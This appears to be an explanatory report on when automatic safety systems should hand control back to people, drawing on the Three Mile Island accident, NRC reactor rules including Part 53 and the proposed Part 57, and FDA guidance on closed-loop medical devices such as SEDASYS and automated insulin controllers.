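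The system had too little water, but the operators concluded that it had too much because the level in the pressuriser was rising. The open valve at the top of that tank was drawing water up into it while steam formed elsewhere in the cooling system. The operators didn't isolate the leak for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted. The presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny concluded that the accident would have remained a relatively minor incident if the emergency cooling had stayed on through the early stages.

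Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, operators at Davis-Besse had also cut back injection with a relief valve stuck open, for much the same reason. The reactor was at low power and the core was undamaged. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors then urged the company to tell operators when they could safely stop injection, but the advice had not reached Three Mile Island by the time of the accident.

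A stronger seal-in might have delayed the operators at Three Mile Island, but it wouldn't have corrected their mistake. They intervened deliberately, so a rule that requires only deliberate action would have allowed it. They needed a better way to tell whether the reactor had enough water.

### When may operators stop emergency cooling?

In bulletins in April 1979, the NRC told the owners of pressurised water reactors to change their instructions to operators. Operators were not to override automatic safety systems unless letting them continue would make the plant unsafe. They were not to judge the amount of water in the reactor by the pressuriser level alone. Once low pressure had started high-pressure injection, they had to keep it running until the plant met specified conditions. For example, they could stop it if it had run for a minimum time and the cooling water was below its boiling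 point by a set margin. If that margin later disappeared, they had to start injection again.

The gap between the water's temperature and its boiling point is called the subcooling margin. It is a better guide than the pressuriser level because it indicates whether the water around the core is likely to be turning into steam. The boiling point depends on pressure:

*subcooling margin = boiling point at the current pressure − water temperature*

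At a pressure of 70 bar, water boils at about 286°C. If the water leaving the core is at 250°C, the margin is 36°C. If a leak then lowers the pressure to 50 bar, where water boils at about 264°C, the margin falls to 14°C, although the water is no hotter. If the procedure required a margin of at least 25°C, an operator who had stopped injection at 70 bar would have to restart it, even if the level in the pressuriser had been rising the whole time.

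Later emergency procedures added further checks. Those for reactors designed by Westinghouse, the largest group of US pressurised water reactors, generally let operators begin to reduce injection only if:

- the subcooling margin is large enough;
- the steam generators can remove heat from the reactor;
- the pressure is stable or rising;
- the pressuriser level is above a minimum.

Operators at Three Mile Island treated a high pressuriser level as a sufficient reason to cut back injection. Under the later procedures, a high enough level is the last condition, and it is necessary but never sufficient. The operators would have met that condition but failed the first one.

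The procedures still let operators stop injection, because too much can also do damage. Cold water at high pressure stresses the reactor vessel, and a completely full system can force water out through its relief valves. The NRC's bulletins therefore made an exception for cases where continued injection would itself be unsafe. This exception is hard to apply, since the operators at Three Mile Island also thought they were preventing an unsafe condition. A specified margin gives operators a test that doesn't depend on which danger worries them more.

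### Departing from the licence in an emergency

Procedures and licence conditions can't cover every accident. Section 50.54(x) of the NRC's regulations therefore lets the company that runs a reactor depart from its licence conditions or technical specifications in an emergency. The action must be reasonable and immediately needed to protect public health and safety. There must also be no immediately apparent action within the licence that would give adequate or equivalent protection.

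Under Section 50.54(y), at least a licensed senior operator must approve the action at an operating reactor before anyone takes it. That person is usually close by. Nobody has to wait for the NRC's permission, but the company must report what it has done.

The test depends on what is apparent at the time. If investigators later find a better option within the licence, that doesn't by itself show that the senior operator was wrong to approve the departure. However, the two paragraphs only remove a legal obstacle. They don't release a seal-in or give the operator a control that the designers left out.

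Approval by a second person works only if that person sees the situation differently or knows more. At Three Mile Island, the supervisors in the control room shared the operators' misunderstanding of the water level, so requiring a senior operator's approval would probably not have saved the core.

### What if the automatic system is wrong?

Restrictions on stopping a protective action are a disadvantage if a faulty sensor or circuit started it. The operator may then be the last defence against an unnecessary action, which seal-in will keep going. Activating a safety function also isn't always the safe response to a failure. Under NRC guidance, a failed reactor trip system should shut the reactor down, but for many other safety functions, a failure should leave pumps and valves as they are.

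Some of the rules aim to prevent unnecessary safety actions from starting. Designers must leave enough room between normal operating conditions and the values that trigger protection to make false starts unlikely. Voting logic prevents one bad sensor from starting an action, unless another channel is already in trip. Operators may also block a signal they know is unnecessary, within the limits on bypasses.

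The 2008 draft lets an operator intervene after an action has started if a procedure directs it, and gives a "verified spurious actuation" as an example. To verify that a signal is false, operators can compare the channels that triggered it with each other and with other readings. If there are only two readings and they disagree, the comparison doesn't show which one is wrong. The NRC therefore asks applicants with two-channel displays to explain how they will keep operators from taking the wrong action in that case.

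Extra gauges don't help if they measure the wrong thing. At Three Mile Island the pressuriser really was filling up, so a second level gauge would have given the same reading and reinforced the operators' mistake. For automatic systems, IEEE 603 calls for inputs that measure the relevant variable directly where practical, and the NRC expects designers to show that any indirect measure is valid in every event for which the system relies on it. Pressuriser level would have failed that test as a measure of the water in the reactor, because it was misleading whenever there was a leak at the top of the pressuriser. The subcooling conditions in effect apply the same standard to the operator's decision.

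Verification also takes time, and an unnecessary action continues in the meantime. Operators may need to verify in the first minutes of an event, when they are assumed under the 30-minute convention to be most likely to make mistakes. The delay is acceptable if the unneeded action does harm slowly, as when injection gradually fills the system. If it does harm quickly, the main protection has to be preventing the false start.

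A shared fault is harder to deal with because it can affect both the automatic system and the operators' check on it. If all the pressure sensors read too low, the system starts injection unnecessarily. The calculated boiling point is also too low, so the subcooling margin looks smaller than it is, and an operator who follows the procedure will keep injecting. That error at least keeps the core covered with water. If the sensors all read too high, injection may fail to start and the margin will look adequate. The operator can still start injection by hand, but only a different kind of reading, such as rising radiation or water collecting in the containment building, would give them a reason to.

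## What must people still do at a reactor designed to need no human action?

Even if a reactor can get through every accident in its safety analysis without human help, US rules require licensed people to run it, monitor it continually, be able to shut it down at once, and deal with emergencies that its designers didn't foresee. These requirements are in Part 53, which covers any type of reactor. NRC (2026) announced the final version on 25 March. Part 53 is optional, as Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes a New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains, so developers can still apply under the older Parts 50 and 52.

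### What counts as self-reliant?

Part 53 divides plants into two classes. At a self-reliant-mitigation facility, the safety case credits no human action to limit the effects of an accident. Every other plant is an interaction-dependent-mitigation facility. The NRC decides which class a plant belongs to when it approves the operating licence, and the owner of a self-reliant plant must make sure that the design continues to qualify. As printed in eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (2026), the rule has five criteria:

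1. The plant meets Part 53's safety criteria, which include dose limits for design-basis accidents, without relying on human action to mitigate events.
2. A probabilistic risk assessment (a study of how likely different accidents are and what they would cause) or another systematic evaluation shows that the plant also meets the limits for the other analysed events without human action.
3. An analysis of the plant's functions, and of who or what performs them, shows that no function required for safety relies on a credited human action.
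4. The plant's response relies only on features that credible human errors can't disable, and that don't credibly need anyone to operate them by hand when equipment fails. The errors include wrong actions (errors of commission) and missed ones (errors of omission).
5. The accident analysis identifies no important human action needed for adequate defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection in case one fails.

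Automatic protection alone does not meet the criterion on human error. A plant would not qualify if a credible mistake could reduce cooling it needs, as happened at Three Mile Island. Designers can meet the criterion with inherent characteristics, such as a core whose power falls as it heats up, or with engineered protection against human failures.

One commenter wanted the rule to list digital software and controls as another way to meet this criterion. NRC (2026) refused in its replies to public comments because it wanted "highly robust mechanisms" against human error. Designers may still use automation to meet the criteria, but they can't assume that software protects against mistakes just because it replaces an operator.

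The Nuclear Energy Institute asked for a time limit, suggesting that a plant should qualify if it needed no operator for 72 hours or seven days. It warned that few designs could meet a criterion with no limit. The NRC replied that a suitable time would depend on the design, and that meeting an arbitrary limit wouldn't show that the plant had reached a defined end state without human action. The criteria therefore apply until the plant reaches that state, however long that takes, but they don't rule out a need for people afterwards.

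The NRC relaxed the criterion on defence in depth. The proposed wording seemed to require every layer of protection to work without people, which could have discouraged designers from giving operators any useful role. The final wording lets operators add to the plant's protection as long as adequate protection doesn't depend on them.

### From fixed crews to general licences

The older rules set a minimum crew. Under Section 50.54(m), a site with one operating reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on each shift. While the reactor is operating, a senior operator must be in the control room and another licensed person must be at the controls. Under Part 53, which has no such minimum, the applicant proposes a staffing plan for its design, and the owner must follow the plan once the NRC approves it.

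Because crews can now differ, the NRC also requires a function allocation, which assigns each safety function to people, automation, equipment or the inherent behaviour of the design. One commenter objected that Part 50 has no equivalent requirement. The NRC replied that existing plants work in similar, well-known ways, while new designs may use operators quite differently. For example, an operator with other jobs around the site may be unable to hear the control-room alarms.

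The operator rules printed in the eCFR differ between the two classes as follows:

| Duty or rule | Interaction-dependent plant | Self-reliant plant |
|---|---|---|
| Operating the controls | Operators and senior operators | Generally licensed reactor operators |
| Directing other operators | Senior operators | Generally licensed reactor operators |
| Staffing plan | Enough operators to maintain safety functions | Enough to monitor fuelled reactors continually, with someone always responsible |
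| Supervising changes to the core, such as loading fuel | A senior operator with no other duties at the time | A generally licensed reactor operator with no other duties at the time |
| Licence | Individual, lasting up to six years | Automatic with the job |
| Initial examinations | NRC approves the programme and each examination | NRC approves the programme |
| Requalification examinations | At least every 24 months | At intervals set in the approved programme |
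| Medical examination | Every two years | No requirement in Part 53 |
| Starting a shutdown | Immediately, from the operator's location | Immediately, from the operator's location |

The rule on supervising core changes doesn't apply to plants that refuel while running at power.

Under Part 53, anyone whose job may involve operating the controls of a self-reliant plant is a generally licensed reactor operator. They hold a licence without applying to the NRC, as long as they follow the conditions in Part 53. They must train on the plant or a simulator and normally pass an examination before taking the job, and they lose the licence when they leave the job. The company sends the NRC a list of their names each year, and the NRC can suspend any individual's licence.

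The Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to license operators, and defines an operator as anyone who manipulates a reactor's controls. The NRC therefore needed some form of licence even where operators have little effect on safety. The Act also requires the NRC to set uniform conditions for licensing. For both reasons, the NRC rejected a proposal to let companies certify their own operators.

The main benefit to owners of using generally licensed operators is less administration. The NRC estimated that a plant with these operators would save about $2 million, although the Nuclear Energy Institute doubted that the burden would fall by much. The NRC also rejected a request for medical examinations like those of other operators, because it doesn't expect generally licensed operators to have a role in safety functions. It kept specific limits on alcohol and drugs, since these operators still handle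 the controls.

### Monitoring, shutdown and emergencies

Part 53 explicitly requires continual monitoring only at self-reliant plants, which depend least on their operators. At an interaction-dependent plant, the staffing plan determines whether staff are always present. Such a plant will probably need continual monitoring too, because operators can't take a credited action if nobody notices it is needed.

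Licensed operators at both types of plant must be able to start a reactor shutdown immediately from wherever they are working. The proposed rule required this only at self-reliant plants. A commenter pointed out that operators at other plants might work off site, and that a designer could leave out the shutdown control if the reactor's power and heat stayed within limits without human action. The NRC agreed and extended the requirement to both types.

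The staffing and human-factors rules don't require a matching control for stopping a safety action. At a self-reliant plant, such a control could count against the design because an operator might use it by mistake. Part 53 therefore keeps the older preference for making safety actions easier to start than to stop.

Generally licensed operators have other duties besides monitoring and shutdown. They must be qualified to:

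- decide whether equipment is fit for service;
- keep radioactive releases within limits;
- judge conditions in an emergency;
- send operations and maintenance staff where they are needed;
- carry out their part of the emergency plan and notify the authorities.

The company must also shut down the plant if an earthquake causes significant damage or shakes the plant beyond a set level. Before restarting, it must show the NRC that the features needed for safe operation have no functional damage or that it has repaired them.

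Part 53 also requires operators at either type of plant to have access to someone with engineering expertise for situations that their training and procedures don't cover. This person needs a relevant degree or a professional engineer's licence, but doesn't have to be on shift. The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted to drop the degree requirement, but the NRC kept it. The role differs from an earlier one at large reactors. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required those plants to have a shift technical advisor to help the crew diagnose accidents.

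The NRC also declined to require a single shift manager with authority over all operations, which it considered too restrictive for the variety of plants that might use Part 53. Companies can still appoint one, but if they don't, the staffing plan and human-factors review must make clear who can make decisions that the operator can't.

### Remote operation and load following

Part 53 doesn't require operators to be on site. The Nuclear Energy Institute asked for a way to run several distant plants from one control centre, and the NRC confirmed that one person can hold a licence for comparable reactors at different sites if the same company runs them. The NRC would not license people to operate a particular design regardless of which company runs it, because training and procedures may differ between companies. These answers remove a licensing obstacle to a shared control centre, but a company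 would still have to show that its staffing and displays were adequate.

The design of a self-reliant plant must let operators receive plant data, send staff promptly and put the emergency plan into effect immediately. A remote operator can shut the reactor down at once but may have to wait for someone to reach a damaged pump or a fire. The staffing plan must cover maintenance, firefighting, security and emergency response, but it no longer has to give the number of people for each.

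Another commenter described a plant where an unlicensed person would choose between preset operating states and automation would do the rest. The NRC said this might be acceptable if the person didn't operate the controls themselves and a licensed operator monitored the plant during any action that could affect reactivity.

Load following involves even less human action. Under Part 53, the term covers only automatic changes in output in response to outside signals, not changes an operator makes by hand. Normally, a licensed person must monitor the plant when someone uses equipment, other than the controls, that may affect its power. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* (2026) waives this rule during load following, when an automatic system may be responsible for refusing unsafe demands. The general duty of continual monitoring still applies at a self-reliant plant.

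### The proposed microreactor rule

The NRC announced a separate framework for microreactors, Part 57, on 24 April 2026. According to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026), applicants would have to show that an accident would expose a person at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem of radiation. The reactor could contain no more than 10 metric tons of combined uranium, thorium and plutonium. The NRC asked for comments by 15 June, including on remote and autonomous operation. Power Magazine's *NRC Unveils Part 57* reports that the NRC expects licensing to take as little as six months to a year.

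The proposal would reduce the role of staff further than Part 53 does, according to Devanney's *Part 57*. Devanney, a blogger critical of the NRC, read the 496-page proposal and concluded that a plant could have no staff on site if the NRC approved. The rule would also create a class of "operator independent" plants, which need no operator action to keep doses beyond the site boundary below the 1 rem limit. Generally licensed operators could run these plants after completing the plant's own training programme, which the NRC would neither approve nor administer. Under Part 53, the NRC must approve the training programme.

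In October 2026, the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants use evidence from government demonstration reactors. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* described it as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the executive order that also prompted Part 57, so Part 57 was probably still a proposal then. Because the rule amended Part 53 as well as Part 50, developers could use such evidence to support a claim that a plant needs no operator. They would have to identify any differences in design, site or hazards between the demonstration reactor and the commercial plant.

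### Does a plant that credits no human action need people?

A self-reliant plant can bring the accidents its safety analysis covers to a safe end state without human action, but it may still need people before or after an accident, or in an event the analysis left out.

Before an accident, the plant depends on the people who maintain it. Suppose a reactor cools itself by drawing air through a duct. The cooling needs no operator action, but it can fail if a maintenance crew leaves a cover over the inlet. Part 53 deals with such mistakes partly through its criterion on human error and partly through maintenance rules. For example, owners must assess the added risk before maintenance starts and correct equipment that performs poorly. The criterion covers only "credible" errors, so it protects against a covered inlet only if the analysts thought of that mistake and judged it credible.

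Part 53 deals with deliberate attacks separately from human error, through security programmes. According to Perkins Coie, owners may rely on the police or other armed responders from outside the site to stop attackers, instead of keeping their own armed force there. This change makes it easier to run a plant with few staff on site, though the plant would still depend on people to defend it. Remote operation adds a further risk, because an attacker might misuse the connection the operator uses to shut the reactor down. If the connection carries only a shutdown command, the worst result is probably a loss of power, but a connection that can change other settings needs much stronger protection.

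Accidents beyond the design basis are harder to assess. The self-reliance criteria cover some of them, because they apply to all the events in the plant's licensing analysis. The NRC considered the plants' risk assessments broad enough, even for large fires and explosions, to drop the separate study of aircraft impacts. Romney Duffey, a commenter, objected that probabilistic assessments have limited capabilities and incomplete lists of scenarios. The NRC replied that it would judge each plant's defence in depth individually. Individual review may lead to better designs, but it can't guarantee that the list of scenarios is complete.

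At a very safe plant, most of the risk can come from rare accidents left out of the safety analysis. If the analysed accidents would cause a serious release once in 10 million years of operation, and the omitted ones once in a million, the true risk would be 11 times the calculated risk. Improving the automatic response to the analysed accidents would hardly reduce it. People might be able to help in the accidents nobody had planned for, if they had enough time and some means of acting.

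Part 53 allows for this possibility. A generally licensed operator can approve an emergency departure from the plant's licence, as a senior operator can at other plants. The NRC also requires engineering expertise on the assumption that some situations will fall outside the procedures. However, the operator may have little written guidance for such a case. Every plant needs procedures for unplanned events, but Part 53 mentions emergency operating procedures and accident management guidelines only "if developed" to address human actions in the events that the plant's licence covers. If the owner of a self-reliant plant has developed neither, an operator facing an unforeseen accident would have to rely on general training, the engineer's advice and whatever controls the designers provided.

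## When must a medical device hand control back to a person?

A closed-loop medical device should hand control back when it can no longer measure or treat the patient reliably enough to continue. This may happen because the device has lost a sensor or because the patient isn't responding even to the maximum dose. The device often can't just switch off, because the patient may need treatment until someone takes over. The manufacturer has to decide what the device does until then and what it shows the person who takes over.

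### Sensor, algorithm and actuator

A closed-loop device has a sensor, a control algorithm and an actuator. The sensor measures something in the patient's body, such as blood pressure. The algorithm compares the reading with a target and calculates how much treatment to give. The actuator, such as a pump or a heater, delivers the treatment. The sensor then measures how the patient's condition has changed, and the cycle repeats.

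Many sensors measure a substitute for the variable that matters. The FDA gives the example of a device that adjusts oxygen for newborns. It is meant to control the oxygen saturation of arterial blood, but continuous blood tests may be impossible, so it relies on a pulse oximeter, which estimates saturation through the skin. Pulse oximeters can be less accurate at low saturations, when the baby most needs the right amount of oxygen.

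The algorithm may also work differently in the device than it did in earlier research. A dosing rule tested in a clinical trial with hourly adjustments may produce different results when a device applies it every minute. Two devices treating the same patient can also affect each other. For example, deeper anaesthesia can lower a patient's blood pressure, so a device controlling the anaesthetic may cause another device to give more of a drug that raises it.

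The FDA recommends that manufacturers follow IEC 60601-1-10, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for developing these controllers. The Slovenian standards institute's edition, SIST (2008), applies to many kinds of algorithm, including neural networks, but only if the feedback comes from the patient, so it would not cover a controller that keeps the air in an incubator at a set temperature. Its introduction warns that classical software validation methods may not be enough to keep risks acceptable in every clinical condition.

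The final draft of an amendment to the standard (IEC, 2020) requires the device to show current values for the target, the treatment, the controlled variable and any other patient measurement the controller uses. The device must also be able to log these values. Someone taking over needs to see the treatment and the controlled variable together, because a normal reading means something different at a low dose than at a high one.

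### Entering and leaving automatic control

Before automatic control begins, the device needs enough information about the patient, its own condition and its surroundings. The FDA calls this information the entrance criteria. Some of it comes from the user and some from the device's own checks. For example, SEDASYS, a sedation system the FDA approved in 2013, wouldn't deliver its drug unless oxygen was available, according to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013).

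The FDA defines exit criteria as the information the device gives the user when automatic control ends, such as the patient's condition and the amount of drug delivered. A device with several automatic modes needs entrance and exit criteria for each one. An anaesthesia system, for example, might have separate algorithms for putting the patient to sleep, keeping them asleep and waking them up. The display should show which mode is running and when it changes, because a user who mistakes the mode may respond wrongly.

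A fault sends the device into a fallback mode, but a person may also need to intervene when all the device's parts are working. For example, a pump may run at its maximum rate for longer than expected without the patient reaching the target. The FDA recommends that the device detect this situation and alert the user. Users should also learn how to switch out of automatic control themselves when the treatment doesn't suit the patient.

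Once a device is in fallback mode, the FDA recommends that nothing impede the user from safely taking over. For example, a nurse shouldn't have to repair a sensor before changing a pump's rate. Seal-in at a reactor works the opposite way because designers can specify in advance when a protective action is complete, whereas the right dose for a patient may depend on things only the person at the bedside can see.

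The FDA sets no minimum response time for device users comparable to the 30-minute convention for reactor operators. Manufacturers should consider how quickly users react, whether they can reach the controls, and how much training they need. As at a reactor, the user must have enough time to respond before harm occurs, including, for a device, the time it takes to reach it. If there isn't enough time, a better alarm may help, or the fallback mode may have to keep the patient safe for longer. The FDA also expects tests showing that users can carry out any response the fallback mode depends on.

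### One handover, step by step

The FDA's guidance describes a drug-delivery device that loses its sensor and continues at a preset rate. The details and numbers in the following version are invented.

A pump is giving an intensive-care patient a drug that raises blood pressure. Without the drug, the patient's average pressure would be 50 mmHg (millimetres of mercury, the usual unit). Each millilitre per hour adds 4 mmHg. The target is 70 mmHg, so the controller has settled on 5 mL per hour. The handover then goes as follows:

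1. The sensor's cable comes loose. The device waits 20 seconds in case the signal returns.
2. The device sounds an alarm, ends automatic control and sets the pump to a preset rate of 4 mL per hour.
3. The screen shows that the device switched modes because it lost the sensor signal. It also shows the new rate, how much drug the patient has received, the recent blood pressure readings and instructions for reconnecting the sensor.
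4. A nurse arrives, measures the pressure with an arm cuff and gives a small extra dose by syringe.
5. The nurse reconnects the sensor. Before automatic control resumes, the device prompts the nurse to enter any treatment given by hand.

If the waiting time in the first step is too short, the device will switch modes whenever the signal briefly drops out, and staff may start to ignore the many unnecessary handovers. If it is too long, the device will adjust a powerful drug using an old reading. The right delay depends on how fast the patient's condition can change, so a delay that is reasonable for insulin could be dangerous for a blood pressure drug.

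The last step matters because the pump has no record of doses given by syringe. Suppose the device may give at most 10 mL in any hour and has already delivered 6 mL. If the nurse has given another 2 mL by hand, only 2 mL remain. Unless the nurse enters that dose, the controller could deliver another 4 mL and exceed the limit.

The FDA also recommends logging mode changes, user inputs and the number of times clinicians intervene. If the patient is harmed, investigators can then check whether the device gave the nurse the right information and when the nurse acted on it.

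### When is a preset rate safer than stopping?

If the pump in this example stopped instead of running at the preset rate, the drug's effect would fade. Suppose it halves every 2 minutes. The patient's pressure would fall from 70 mmHg to 60 after 2 minutes, 55 after 4 and about 52 after 6. If harm begins below 55 mmHg and the nurse takes 6 minutes to arrive and take over, that would be 2 minutes too late. At the preset rate, the pressure would settle at 66 mmHg and the nurse would have more time.

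The preset rate could be the wrong choice if the patient's condition changes while the sensor is disconnected. Suppose harm also begins above 100 mmHg. If nobody intervenes, stopping the pump takes the patient to the pressure they would have without the drug, and the preset rate takes them to 16 mmHg above it:

| Pressure without the drug | If the pump stops | At the preset rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 39 mmHg | Too low | Too low |
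| 39 to 55 mmHg | Too low | Within limits |
| 55 to 84 mmHg | Within limits | Within limits |
| 84 to 100 mmHg | Within limits | Too high |
| Above 100 mmHg | Too high | Too high |

The last good reading was 70 mmHg at 5 mL per hour, which implies a pressure of 50 mmHg without the drug. The preset rate was therefore the safer choice when the sensor failed. The 50 mmHg estimate becomes less reliable the longer the patient waits, so the preset rate can only be temporary.

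The designer could instead have the pump continue at its last automatic rate, which would suit the patient better if the sensor had been accurate until it failed. But if the sensor had been reading 20 mmHg too low, the controller would have raised the rate to 10 mL per hour, and the patient's true pressure would be 90 mmHg. Continuing at that rate would preserve the error after the pump stopped using the faulty sensor. A rate chosen in advance avoids this problem, but it doesn't account for what the patient has needed in the past hour.

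### Insulin, ventilation and anaesthesia

Suspending insulin when glucose is falling reduces the risk of a dangerously low level, which can make a person lose consciousness. FDA's *Product Classification* includes controllers that temporarily suspend insulin and later resume it, depending on glucose readings and set thresholds. But people with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin of their own, so if delivery stops for many hours, they can develop diabetic ketoacidosis, in which acids build up in the blood. The safe response to a lost glucose sensor therefore depends on whether the person's glucose was rising or falling and how long the interruption lasts.

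A patient who can't breathe without a ventilator may survive only minutes if it stops. Some of these patients live at home, and ISO (2023) sets a standard for home ventilators operated by people without clinical training. If a ventilator that adjusts oxygen automatically loses its oxygen sensor, it can stop adjusting the oxygen, but it must keep the patient breathing. Designers can also set limits that the algorithm can't override. For instance, the FDA says a closed-loop device delivering oxygen and anaesthetic gas shouldn't give less than 21% oxygen, about the proportion in ordinary air.

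For anaesthetics, the safe state depends on how deeply the patient needs to be asleep. During major surgery, a patient whose anaesthetic stops could wake up, and may be unable to tell anyone if another drug has paralysed their muscles. During a colonoscopy under light sedation, waking up is unpleasant but usually less dangerous than too much sedative, which can stop the patient's breathing. Stopping the drug may therefore be the right response to a breathing problem during the colonoscopy, but not during major surgery, where a ventilator is already breathing for the patient.

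### A loop can hide a patient's decline

Automatic control can make a patient who is getting worse appear stable. The FDA warns that a device may keep a monitored variable normal by changing the treatment, so the alarm on the patient monitor never sounds. Someone adjusting the treatment by hand might notice the problem because they would have to keep changing the dose.

Suppose the patient in the invented blood pressure example is bleeding internally. The pressure the patient would have without the drug falls from 50 mmHg to 38 and then to 22. The controller raises the drug's infusion rate from 5 mL per hour to 8 and then to 12, which keeps the measured pressure at 70. If 12 mL per hour is the pump's maximum, the measured pressure will fall with any further decline, but by then the device can do nothing more to correct it.

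If the sensor comes loose at this point, the preset rate of 4 mL per hour, which was safe earlier, will give the patient only a third of the drug they need, and their pressure will fall to 38 mmHg. A nurse who sees only the last reading of 70 mmHg has no reason to expect this, but one who sees that the dose has more than doubled may start looking for a cause.

For this reason, the FDA recommends showing the current and past amounts of treatment, with alarms where necessary. In this example, an alarm that sounds when the pump reaches its maximum would come late. An alarm that sounds when the dose doubles would come earlier, but it could also sound whenever a clinician deliberately raised the target. The FDA leaves the choice of alarm to the manufacturer.

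### Insulin controllers at home

FDA set special controls for automated insulin controllers, in section 862.1356 of Title 21, after reviewing Control-IQ. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) requires manufacturers to show that treatment remains safe when the controller's connection to another device is interrupted, lost or restored. Tests must show that the system correctly handles and records critical events during the interruption, including commands, malfunctions and blockages in the pump.

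Restoring a connection can be as risky as losing it. Suppose a controller commands the pump to deliver 2 units of insulin and the connection drops before the pump confirms the dose. If the controller repeats the command after reconnecting, the wearer may receive 4 units. If it counts the first dose as delivered, the wearer may receive none. A safer design would compare the controller's records with the pump's before giving more insulin. The regulation doesn't require this check, but it does require the controller to store its commands and the confirmations it receives.

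The sensor, controller and pump may come from different companies. The FDA normally allows a controller to use only glucose sensors and pumps that the agency has cleared for this kind of connection. The devices must share information such as battery level, remaining insulin and how long the sensor will last. A controller with this information could warn the wearer at bedtime that the sensor will expire overnight, which would avoid a handover during sleep. Manufacturers must also agree on who will handle complaints, investigations and reports of harm.

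Connected devices can also separate the algorithm from the screen that alerts the user. The Medtronic algorithm in FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026), which suspends insulin when it predicts low glucose, has no user interface, so its alerts appear on a compatible pump or in a phone app. If the alerts appear on a phone and its battery dies, the wearer might not know that control has been handed back unless the pump also sounds an alarm.

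The special controls don't specify a fallback mode, so manufacturers can choose one if they convince the FDA that it is safe. The clearance file for the Omnipod 5, as reproduced by Innolitics, describes a limited automatic mode that begins when the controller has received no sensor data for at least 20 minutes. In this mode, the pump gives no more than the preprogrammed background insulin. Full automatic control resumes when a valid glucose reading arrives. The same mode covers the warm-up period of a new sensor, when nothing has failed but the device lacks the information for full automatic control.

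This fallback mode doesn't depend on an immediate response from the wearer, who may be asleep. The limit on background insulin reduces the risk of a large unobserved dose, while any insulin the pump delivers helps prevent the problems that a complete stop could cause. But the preset amount may still be too much after exercise or too little during an illness. The wearer can choose manual mode, which turns the algorithm off. FDA (2025) cleared a version of the Omnipod 5 algorithm with both manual and automated modes.

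Since no clinician supervises the device at home, the manufacturer must show in a human factors study that intended users can operate it safely. A training plan for users and healthcare providers is also required. The instructions must rule out use in children unless clinical data or other information shows that it is safe for them. These rules make wearers more likely to manage a handover, but they can't ensure that anyone is awake to notice it.

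### SEDASYS in the clinic

SEDASYS gave propofol, a fast-acting sedative, to adults having a colonoscopy or an examination of the upper digestive tract. The FDA approved SEDASYS for people who were healthy or had only mild illness. The clinical team entered a dose rate, and the system calculated a starting dose and delivered it over 3 minutes. It measured blood oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. It also tested responsiveness by prompting patients with a sound or vibration to squeeze a handset.

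The FDA described different responses for different signs of trouble:

| Condition | What the system did | What the clinician had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Blood oxygen below 96% | Raised the oxygen flow to at least 8 litres per minute | Whether the patient needed anything else |
| Yellow alarm, for example at 92% blood oxygen | Paused propofol, then resumed at a lower rate when the alarm cleared | Whether the reduced dose was suitable |
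| Red alarm for low blood oxygen or stopped breathing | Stopped propofol | When to restart it by hand |
| Red alarm for heart rate or blood pressure | Left the propofol dose unchanged | Whether to stop propofol |

The system stopped the propofol on its own only for signs closely linked to too much sedation. When its measurements couldn't identify the cause of a problem, it alerted the physician and left the decision to them. Low blood pressure, for example, could come from a vasovagal reaction, a reflex that slows the heart and widens the blood vessels, and reducing the propofol might not be the right treatment for that.

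The rules for restarting also depended on the danger. After a yellow alarm, the system could resume the drug by itself at a lower rate, but after a red alarm for low oxygen or stopped breathing, a clinician had to restart it. Requiring a manual restart makes it more likely that someone will examine the patient before sedation continues. The Omnipod 5 doesn't need the wearer to restart it, which is useful at night but means a misleading first reading could bring full automatic control back too soon.

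Clinicians could also give an extra dose of propofol during a red alarm. For an 80 kg patient, this was 20 mg over about 16 seconds. If the alarm was for low oxygen or stopped breathing, the system warned the clinician but didn't block the dose. This helps if a sensor has slipped and the patient is breathing normally, but it is dangerous if the clinician wrongly dismisses a true alarm. Reactor designers usually make a protective action much harder to override, but reactor operators have to rely on instruments, while a clinician can check the patient directly.

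SEDASYS could depend on trained people because the procedure took place in a clinic. The Gray Sheet's *J&J’s Computer-Assisted Sedation System Gets FDA Panel Nod* reported that an FDA advisory panel supported approval in 2009, provided the labelling required a three-person team. But the agency refused approval that year, citing concerns about the device. The manufacturer appealed, and FDAnews' *J&J’s Persistence With Sedasys Pays Off With Approvable Letter* (2012) reported that the two sides had reached an agreement.

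The eventual approval restricted who could use the system and where. Johnson & Johnson said in *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) for the SEDASYS System* that it would supply only facilities where an anaesthesia professional was immediately available to help or advise. The person giving the sedation also needed training in managing propofol's effects on the heart and breathing. The anaesthesia professional didn't have to run each procedure, but had to be near enough to rescue the patient if the system and the team failed to keep them safe.

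The FDA also required post-approval studies of how users responded to alarms and when anaesthesia professionals had to rescue patients, according to Innolitics' *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System*. The results would help the FDA decide whether to remove the requirement to have such a professional available. Emergencies are rare, so it is hard to show that the professional isn't needed. If a study of 1,000 procedures recorded no rescues, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. Rescues are also an imperfect measure of need, since a professional nearby may step in before the team has had time to solve the problem itself.

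## How do regulators judge whether an action or its harm can be reversed?

Regulators have no single test for reversibility. Medical device rules often classify harm by whether the patient could recover from it. Reactor rules seldom mention reversibility and rely mostly on time margins and safe states. An action's irreversibility is not enough by itself to require a person's approval in either field.

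### Three meanings of "reversible"

An action can be reversible in one way and irreversible in another. Three questions need separate answers:

- Can someone cancel the command before it takes full effect?
- Can someone return the machine to its earlier state?
- Can anyone undo the harm?

An insulin pump user who orders too large a dose can cancel whatever the pump hasn't delivered yet and then use the pump normally. Most people recover fully from the insulin already delivered if they take sugar, but very low glucose that lasts too long can cause brain damage. By contrast, nobody can stop the control rods halfway through a reactor trip, but operators can restart the plant once they understand the cause, and the harm is usually just lost electricity.

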